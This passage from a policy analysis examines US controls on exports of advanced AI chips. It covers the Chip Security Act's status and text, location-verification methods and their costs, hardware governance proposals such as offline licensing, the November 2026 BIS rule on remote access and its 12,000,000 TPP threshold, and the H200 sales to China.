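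An export check needs very little of this data. To confirm that a particular chip is near Singapore, the verifier needs the chip's certificate and one signed, timed reply, but not the chip's temperature or workload. Nvidia has combined a maintenance product and a compliance check in one tool, which is convenient for Nvidia and many customers. But a neocloud that has to accept the check may also have to hand over operating data that no export rule requires. Separating the maintenance product from the check would remove much of the privacy objection.

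It would also make the check easier for others to run. Once Nvidia issues a certificate, anyone who has it can verify the chip's signature. BIS could therefore run its own landmarks, or an independent auditor could run them and pass on only the results. Avellar and Grunewald name BIS, exporters and accredited auditors as the three possible verifiers. But the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting auditors, and BIS is short of staff and money.

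Independent verification matters most when the result is unwelcome, as it was with Megaspeed. If half of a large neocloud's chips stopped replying, Nvidia would know first and would have to decide whether to wait for an explanation, stop sales or tell the government. A second verifier that received the same replies directly from the chips would not have to wait for Nvidia to decide.

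## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require checks that exported AI chips have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. Nvidia's tracking requirement covers only its neocloud customers outside the United States, while the Act would also cover chips from other designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would write the rules and receive any reports of problems.

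Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. In the House its main sponsors are the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster, a former particle physicist.

### Status on 4 December 2026

Neither chamber has passed the Act. It has come closest to becoming law as a provision attached to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July the Senate's negotiators planned to add it to the defence bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks's office. But on 14 July Democrats blocked the whole bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate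 Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that on 23 November the Senate's chip restrictions were still in a proposed amendment, and that the bill the House had passed contained nothing comparable. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* makes the Act sound more settled than it was by describing it as already part of the Senate's version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compared the two chambers' bills in October, used the Senate Armed Services Committee's text.

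On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Scott's was the last approval needed and that negotiators had made few changes. They had softened the MATCH Act, part of the same package, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

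The final text of the defence bill was not yet public on 4 December. Both chambers still have to pass it and President Trump has to sign it. As of November, he had not endorsed the Act. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the Act again.

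### How the text changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the bill as Cotton introduced it. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a much longer version, which Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the House's defence bill. This longer version is probably a good guide to the final one, since the Senate's negotiators took up the Act about two weeks later, though their wording may differ.

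| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Advanced chips, and computers containing them, in the export classes for AI hardware | Similar classes, but only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
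| Methods | Left open | Inspection, company attestation, network signal or another reliable method |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information about diversion or tampering | BIS may require them when a check can't rule out diversion |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if the Commerce Department finds them appropriate | Optional even then |

The classes in the table include 3A090, which BIS defines by total processing performance, so an H100 falls well within it. Huizenga's version excludes ordinary processors, network switches, gaming cards and every chip in the United States. Excluding gaming cards spares exporters a lot of paperwork, but Chinese workshops already rebuild these cards with extra memory for AI work.

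A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Commerce Department adds. Checking whether a chip has gone to one of these countries is easier than finding out exactly where it is. For example, a fast reply from a chip to a server in Singapore can show that the chip isn't in China, even if it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or neighboring Johor, Malaysia.

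Neither version names a single party that must carry out the checks. In practice, the 2025 bill would have put the duty on the exporter, because the chip needed its location check before export. Huizenga's version requires the department to clarify in its regulations who is responsible, and lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. A foundry such as TSMC has no duty to fit a mechanism unless it also designed the chip.

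The later text made reports optional rather than compulsory, but it could reach cases that the 2025 bill missed. The 2025 bill required a licence holder to report only after it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company that avoided learning such things had nothing to report. Under the later text, BIS could demand a report when a chip does not respond, after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. That would have covered Megaspeed's unopened boxes. Reuters, in a December summary in The Standard, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion, so the final version may make reports compulsory again.

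BIS could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone who designs, sells, guards or distributes the chips to provide the necessary details. This is close to the central register that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed. Such a record would be valuable even without new technology, because a seller could check whether a buyer's earlier purchases were accounted for.

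If the president signed the Act in late December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms in July 2027 and propose its rules in September. The requirement would begin at the end of 2027. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after that, so it seems not to cover hardware already in a foreign data centre until that hardware moves or changes hands. BIS could still check where those older chips are.

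### Inspection, attestation and signal

The simplest permitted method is a periodic inspection or inventory at the approved site. It works on boxed and broken chips and requires no new software. But the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly passed this kind of check twice with a warehouse of replicas. The text does not specify how inspectors must choose machines or whether they must switch any on, and the inspection's usefulness would depend on those details.

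A company can instead attest periodically that it can account for all its chips. This attestation is a declaration by the company, unlike cryptographic attestation, in which a chip signs a report. The option is meant mainly for American companies and their subsidiaries, though the Commerce Department can approve other firms it considers reliable. An American company must certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

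The 2026 text includes a condition that the company do repairs itself or directly supervise them, but not every draft of the bill has this condition. Another draft, published by the House Rules Committee, lists the same three routes to compliance but requires only secure "control and operation". The repair condition makes sense as a guard against smuggling, since a chip sent to a workshop may never come back or may be swapped for a different one. However, an owner who uses an independent repairer unsupervised could lose the easiest way of complying. Microsoft can supervise its own technicians, but a smaller cloud company that sends boards out for repair would have to use one of the other routes.

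The third route is a network signal, usually called a ping, in which the chip answers a trusted server and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying MIT Technology Review, describes this as the hardest of the three to evade. The Act's text allows methods to be combined, and a sensible rule would pair pings with random inspections, because a ping fails when the chip is off or has no connection.

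All three routes only help find out where a chip is, or at least where it isn't, and none of them stops a diverted chip from working. Under Huizenga's version, the Act also can't be read as an instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

### Can it be done?

People disagree about feasibility partly because they have different methods in mind. Inspecting a warehouse is feasible, but in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

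Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. On 12 November he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill and wants it to look practical. Also, engineers who say that something can be built may not mean that it will work on a million chips against owners who are trying to cheat.

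Nvidia's later actions are better evidence than a remembered conversation. Eighteen days after Foster's interview, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify locations for BIS audits. Nvidia must therefore believe that some form of remote location check is feasible, though it hasn't shown that its own method would resist a determined smuggler. In March, it was reasonable to object that the strict delay-based version was untested, and that objection is still reasonable where owners try to cheat.

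The bill also allows for the engineers being wrong. It directs the Commerce Department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act takes effect, and to recommend only mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective. If signals proved unreliable, the department could use inspections instead.

### Who would pay, and how much

The official cost estimate is small because it covers only extra staff at BIS. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to BIS at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten more employees, at about $240,000 each per year, to write the regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Congress would have to provide the money separately.

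The estimate mostly leaves out the cost to companies. BIS can already refuse to license these chips, so the budget office does not treat new licence conditions as a mandate on business. It counts only the requirement that unlicensed firms provide information, which it expects to cost them less than its reporting threshold of $214 million a year.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute at Georgetown University, concluded that the signal was also the cheapest of the three routes, according to Infobae. This may be because the cost of inspections grows with the number of sites, while the same landmark servers can check almost any number of chips.

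Suppose that an inspection costs $15,000 and that BIS wants four a year at each of 500 foreign data centres:

500 × 4 × $15,000 = $30 million a year

IAPS estimated that a software-only signal system would cost under $1 million for several years. The inspection price is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to reverse the comparison. Following up failed checks would narrow the gap.

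Either route is cheap for a large site. At the Lui purchase order's price of $280,000 a server, a data centre with 1,000 servers holds $280 million of hardware, and its four inspections would cost about 0.02% of that each year. A university with five servers would pay more than 4% of its hardware's value. If BIS required inspections everywhere, they would burden small honest buyers far more than large ones, which is a good reason to let small buyers use the signal.

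### Would it deter smugglers?

Supporters argue that smuggling continues because buyers expect no one to check. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, tied the bill to the Super Micro charges and to his committee's report on DeepSeek's use of restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

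A check after delivery doesn't bring back a chip, so its deterrent effect depends on what the buyer still has to lose. A cloud company that plans to order every year would be foolish to let half its chips disappear. A shell company may need only one order. If the markup on a B300 server was around $450,000, as Chinese prices in June 2026 suggest, a shell company that diverted a single order of 100 servers could make

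100 × $450,000 = $45 million

before expenses, and then close. Location checks would work much better if BIS also limited the size of a new customer's first order and allowed the next one only after the first chips had answered.

The checks might deter sellers more than smugglers. A server maker that ships 2,000 more chips to a customer after 2,000 earlier ones stop responding to the checks could hardly claim ignorance. Breaking the Act's rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences.

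### Security and foreign buyers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location checks could weaken the systems that use the chips, including those of allied countries. Any code that answers messages from a network can have flaws. Super Micro tried three times to repair one signature check, which shows how long a flaw can survive in firmware that every customer relies on.

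The added risk is small if the code can only return a signed reply. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it requires an explicit analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the study of stronger mechanisms, due two years after enactment. By then the original mechanisms would have been compulsory for a year, so Congress would do better to require that analysis before the first rule.

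BIS's record of chips may be a more attractive target for thieves than the chips' replies, because a single break-in could reveal the location and user of every covered AI chip outside the United States, including those that belong to allied ministries and military contractors. BIS could reduce the danger by storing only a country or region for most chips, since checking for diversion under the bill rarely requires a street address.

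Both sides overstate their case on kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The bill's clause on kill switches only prevents anyone from reading the Act as a direction to require one. Another clause preserves the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports, which the department might one day try to use to demand a switch. But critics can't fairly call the 2026 text a kill-switch mandate. The 2025 bill gave them better grounds, because it ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and made any mechanism the department chose compulsory. Huizenga's version dropped that wording.

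Foreign buyers may care less about this clause than about what Congress does next. The checks apply to them and not to American owners, and one of the bill's sponsors already plans something stricter. China used the bill in its case against the H20 while the bill was still a proposal. A customer in India or the Gulf who has to accept an American location check might order some chips elsewhere just to avoid depending on a single supplier.

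Senator Tom Cotton's answer was that checks would let the United States sell more. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries*, published by his office in May 2025, quoted him as saying that the measures would help to "expand access to U.S. technology". The 2025 bill anticipated larger and faster shipments to partners, and the 2026 text calls for the department to recommend looser controls for chips with a working mechanism. This is a version of the wide-sale claim in which location checks serve some of the purposes of vendor support. It would be more persuasive if the bill promised looser controls, but the current text introduces the checks in a year and provides only for a recommendation on loosening.

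The department may also waive the requirements if three conditions all hold: the requirements place an undue burden on American competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and the department's other export powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips that lack such checks. Congress must receive a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver.

### Why make the checks compulsory?

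Nvidia already requires some customers to use its tool, so its lawyers could argue that the law is unnecessary. Nvidia can change a voluntary scheme in a week when someone finds a flaw, whereas BIS would need a new rule or at least new guidance. Foreign customers may also accept a supplier's condition more readily than an order from the US government.

A vendor that checks strictly may lose customers to one that doesn't. If Nvidia cut off a neocloud because its chips had stopped responding to checks, the neocloud could try AMD. A law that applies to both companies removes the incentive to check less strictly. It also takes away the vendor's discretion over whether to disclose failures. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed but did not mention the obstructed inspections in its public reassurances that autumn. If BIS required reports on failed checks, Nvidia would have to tell the government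 about a similar failure even if it preferred to wait.

Making a check mandatory doesn't make it effective. The Commerce Department could satisfy Huizenga's text by requiring annual visits and signed declarations, both of which Company-1 allegedly faked. Nvidia could run a strict signal check even without a mandate. So the rule BIS writes in 2027 will matter more than the vote in Congress.

### Operating licences

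Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. If a government could refuse to renew the licence, this would amount to a kill switch that works by default, and all the objections that Nvidia and China raise would apply. It would also make stolen chips useless, which the Chip Security Act can't do.

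*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had already described "offline licensing", in which the owner periodically loads a signed file that lets the chip keep working. Someone can download the file on another computer and carry it in by hand, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. A ministry that isolates its servers could use this system, but it would still need permission from a foreign government or company for each new file.

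A shorter licence limits how long a smuggled chip is useful, but it requires customers to put more trust in whoever issues the licence. A smuggled chip could work for up to a year with a one-year licence, while a one-week licence would soon make it worthless. But with a one-week licence, a fault in the licensing office or a dispute between governments could also stop an honest customer's data centre within days.

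### Limits built into the hardware

The RAND paper's other mechanism, the "fixed set", lets a chip connect at high speed only to a preset group of other chips. A buyer can run useful jobs but can't easily combine thousands of chips to train a very large model. The mechanism was meant to let American companies export chips that would otherwise be too powerful.

A rough calculation shows why it might work. An H100 can do about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, and large training runs achieve around 40% of that. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a set of 256 chips would need

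10²⁶ ÷ (256 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 10⁹ seconds, or about 31 years

Owners could still join several sets over slower links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported a training method called DiLoCo that needed 500 times less communication between groups of chips in their experiments. Methods like this could weaken the limit, and foreign owners would already have RAND's chips by the time the methods improved.

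*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, goes further by proposing a second processor beside the AI chip, which would monitor the chip and enforce rules that the parties could later change. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The design would be open so that buyers and rival governments could examine it. The second processor could also sign a statement about a training run without revealing the data or the model weights.

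The proposal is meant to support international agreements as well as address smuggling. If two governments agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, each chip's guarantee processor would count its operations in a run and sign the total, and inspectors would add up the totals from all the chips that took part. Neither government would have to show the other its code. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* similarly considers having chips report how much computing a training run used and how the cluster was arranged.

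Such an agreement would still depend on knowing where the chips are. The $510 million of servers that allegedly left for China in the spring of 2025 could have held about 14,500 chips. If they were H100s outside any monitoring system, they could complete the forbidden run in

10²⁶ ÷ (14,500 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 million seconds, or under seven months

The register and location checks in the Chip Security Act would be a modest start on that problem. But the Act covers only chips outside the United States, and a rival government would want the chips inside it counted too.

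Guarantee processors would also have to withstand years of tampering by hostile owners. An enclosure that makes a chip unusable when opened would stop a smuggler from removing the monitor, but it would also stop an independent technician from replacing a failed part. Owners would then depend completely on a few trusted workshops for repairs. These designs need new hardware, so even an immediate order from Congress would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

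## The November 2026 rule on remote access

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. Since October 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a US licence to buy the fastest chips in any country. But it could apparently rent the same chips from a foreign data centre, upload its data and download the trained model. Renting had an advantage over smuggling, because the data centre could keep its warranty, its firmware updates and its access to Nvidia's engineers.

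Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips while demand in China fell. They assume some of these chips were smuggled onwards, but see little reason for a Chinese company to risk smuggling when it could apparently rent the chips legally.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It has been in force since 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

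### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre outside the United States that gives "covered" companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings for total processing performance. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

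An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to covered companies without crossing the threshold. The National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
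| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

With 757 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, under the assumptions used for RAND's fixed set. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which 757 H100s would provide in about five months. So the rule prevents a Chinese tenant at a single data centre from doing the largest training runs, but still lets it train a fairly capable model.

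TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work, so a Chinese company that rents 757 H100s all year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend seems to exceed it.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, the total is

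2 × 400 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

and the operator is over the threshold, although each site alone has only about half the permitted amount.

A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because BIS counts chips by data centre, not by tenant. If the company then connected the clusters with its own software, they might count as linked, but the operators might not know. The slow connections between clusters would make training harder, though methods such as DiLoCo reduce that problem.

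### Who has to know what

BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about the know-your-customer checks a data centre runs on its own customers, and to be able to hand that information over. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. The exporter also has to warn the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

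The data-centre operator has to know who its tenants are, who owns or controls them, and sometimes whom they work for. If a Singaporean start-up trains a model for a Chinese company, the start-up's chips count towards the threshold. The operator can see the name on an account but may be unable to tell who will receive the finished model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the licence requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

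The tenant knows all of this, but it neither supplies nor holds the hardware, so the licence requirement doesn't apply to it. An operator that asks a tenant who owns it may get an incomplete answer.

The tenant's owner is the hardest party to identify. A company register can name a shareholder without showing who gives the shareholder instructions. BIS wants the checks to cover indirect ownership and control, so that companies can't avoid them through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed's changes of owner show why that matters.

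BIS had already used this approach in January 2026 for licensed chip sales to China. Under that rule, recipients of the chips must screen their own remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

One exemption also requires someone to know what the tenant is computing. The licence requirement doesn't apply to chips that covered companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, provided that the supplier files a report with BIS. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It spares ordinary shopping sites and social media companies, but the same GPU can rank videos and later train a language model. The operator may be unable to tell which it is doing, especially if the tenant uses confidential computing.

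### A lawful data centre whose customers change

Suppose a Norwegian company opens a data centre with 2,000 H100s in January 2027. Sending chips to Norway doesn't in itself trigger a licence requirement. The supplier checks the company's tenants and finds only one covered customer, a Chinese online retailer.

| Month | What happens | H100s available to covered companies | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
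| January | The retailer rents 400 chips | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| April | The retailer expands to 700 | 700 | 11,082,400 |
| June | A Chinese company buys a German games studio that rents 100 | 800 | 12,665,600 |

In June the data centre crosses the threshold, although no chips have moved and the studio's staff are doing the same work as before. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, so the operator now needs authorisation. It could apply for a licence or take back 43 chips from its Chinese-owned customers to return to 757.

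But the operator first has to find out about the takeover, which it could miss for years if it checks ownership only when a customer signs up. An operator that honestly doesn't know may have a defence, but ignoring newspaper reports of the sale would look like wilful blindness. The supplier's January check was accurate at the time but doesn't cover later changes, so a careful supplier will probably ask for regular updates.

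The retailer's 700 chips might be exempt if it uses them only to recommend products, but not if it also uses them to write product descriptions.

### Licences for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the tenants are. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. When reviewing applications, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

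Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence. Instead, their suppliers have to send BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. But the exception applies only to the five-country requirement. If Amazon wanted to rent Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP from that data centre, the hardware would still need a licence.

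An American headquarters is a convenient test, but it doesn't prove that a buyer is honest. The companies in the Gatekeeper and Lui cases were American. A similar company that named itself as the recipient in Malaysia might need only a monthly report, though that would at least give BIS a record of the sale.

The choice of countries is also debatable. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years passed through Southeast Asia. Brazil is harder to explain, since the large smuggling prosecutions concern Asian routes. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement that exempts certain preapproved companies.

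Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips, according to the 2025 statistics in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. This gap is a good reason not to treat sales figures as evidence of smuggling. It also means invoices and servers often take different routes, so inspectors have a harder time matching them.

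The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it will probably need to if smugglers move their shell companies elsewhere.

### Existing operators and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November, they have until 17 February 2027. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* wrongly gives this as the date the whole rule takes effect.

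Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, so a slow decision by BIS could force an operator that follows the rule to cut off customers. The rule doesn't define "significant", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP. According to WilmerHale, the rule also doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips.

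The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country unless an exception applied. Eighteen allies had an exception, and for many other countries BIS would have presumed approval up to a national cap. A customer outside the embargoed countries could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

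BIS has removed the country tiers, the small-order exception and the controls on model weights. An honest data-centre operator in Poland, which was not among the 18 allies, no longer faces the prospect of a cap and can generally buy as many chips as it wants if it doesn't serve many Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator needs a licence even for a small order that the earlier rule would have exempted. BIS kept its worldwide authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so an operator can't avoid the new rule by buying a server assembled in Taiwan.

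BIS also tightened the rules for chips made at foreign foundries. Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer isn't a controlled AI chip. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel that don't already have BIS approval (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### Did the older rules already cover rental?

BIS claims that some of this rental was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or parent in China. BIS now says the rule "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. Under its interpretation, a chip was also "for" a Chinese company if that company paid for it, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation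 to disclose the violation voluntarily.

Under this reading, there is no minimum size. A data centre with 200 H100s that rented 150 to one Chinese company would be far below 12,000,000 TPP, but the Chinese company would have 75% of the computing power.

BIS has a reasonable argument where a supplier knew that a Chinese company was paying for a whole cluster and would be its only user, because it is natural to say the chips are "for" that company, wherever they are. Megaspeed's recorded deals with Alibaba's subsidiary may be an example, if they went ahead.

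The claim is much weaker for ordinary cloud services. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. According to a June alert from Holland & Knight (2026), BIS told genuine data-centre operators in May 2026 that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips. That guidance applied only to operators that otherwise followed the regulations, but those operators would have had little reason to think they were breaking the law.

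Even supporters of the new rule described rental as a gap in the law, not as an already illegal practice that only needed enforcement. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

A company that discloses past rentals might be reporting lawful conduct as a violation, but staying silent risks a larger penalty if BIS is right that the rentals were unlawful. US law largely exempts export controls from the usual court challenges to regulations, so the question may not be settled until BIS penalises someone.

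### The Remote Access Security Act

It is also unclear whether Congress has given BIS the power to regulate remote access at all. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give BIS clear authority over foreign users who reach controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets.

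Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they already have, so BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacks this one. The new rule also mostly regulates the chips that a cloud service uses rather than the service itself, and BIS's definition of an in-country transfer already included a change of use. This argument should work fairly well for new exports. It is weaker for the Norwegian operator, whose chips stay in the same racks under the same owner while a customer changes hands. The bill would remove most of that doubt for future rentals, but not for those between 2023 and 2026.

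### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS will have to process licence applications from five more countries and from data centres that serve Chinese companies. It will also have to read the monthly reports, the recommender reports and any voluntary disclosures. This paperwork could help BIS choose which sites to visit, but only if it has enough staff to read it and make the visits, and it is short of inspectors.

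BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. If so, BIS may not have wanted the rule it now has to implement.

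Most of the checking will again fall to sellers and data centres. A dishonest cloud company could fake a list of tenants with much less effort than the replicas in the Super Micro case must have taken. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could show that a cluster is busy, but not whose work it is running. An auditor could compare the customer list with the operator's bank records to see who is paying for 800 H100s, but a shell company could both sign the contract and make the payments.

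BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Stan reports that possible penalties include import restrictions and new licence requirements. Such threats may get more attention from a government than a licence condition does, but the penalties would also affect companies that had followed the rules.

### Foreign operators and their governments

The rule makes American chips a less predictable investment for foreign operators. Hendrichs expects months of delay for new projects that involve companies with Chinese links, and says lenders will wait if a borrower can't tell them when its chips will arrive. Some data-centre deals in Malaysia were already on hold before the rule. Operators also have to give suppliers information about their own customers, and some suppliers, like Nvidia, compete with the operators.

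Telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips face the same licence requirement, even if they have no Chinese customers. Hendrichs says the rule affects firms that rent from an American cloud company less, so it encourages the others to rent too. That suits the US government, which can supervise a few large American companies more easily than hundreds of foreign ones. But renting also makes it easier for an American supplier to cut those users off.

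Some operators may benefit, because obtaining a licence and passing regular audits could help them reassure lenders and cautious customers, especially after the Megaspeed affair. The Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, though he said it was unclear how the rule would affect individual companies' financing. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

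*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that calls the country a "trusted international business hub" and says it does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce foreign export controls but could help US officials check companies there. He also said his government knows exactly how the chips in Singapore's data centres are deployed. If its records include the tenants and their owners, they could provide the information that exporters will find hardest to get. On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology.

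## The H200 sales to China and the open-market argument

The remote-access rule restricts what Chinese companies can rent abroad, but since January 2026 BIS policy has allowed them to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory, for use in China. These sales are the closest thing so far to a test of the claim that selling American chips widely, with support, is safer than restricting them. The test went badly, mainly because the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

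### From the announcement to the rule

President Trump announced the H200 sales on social media on 8 December 2025. NDTV's *Trump Says US Will Allow Sale Of Nvidia H200 AI Chips* quotes him as allowing shipments to "approved customers in China, and other countries", with 25% going to the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal excluded the faster Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation. The Wire China points out that on the day the government opened this lawful route for H200s, the Justice Department also revealed Operation Gatekeeper and described a network that smuggled them.

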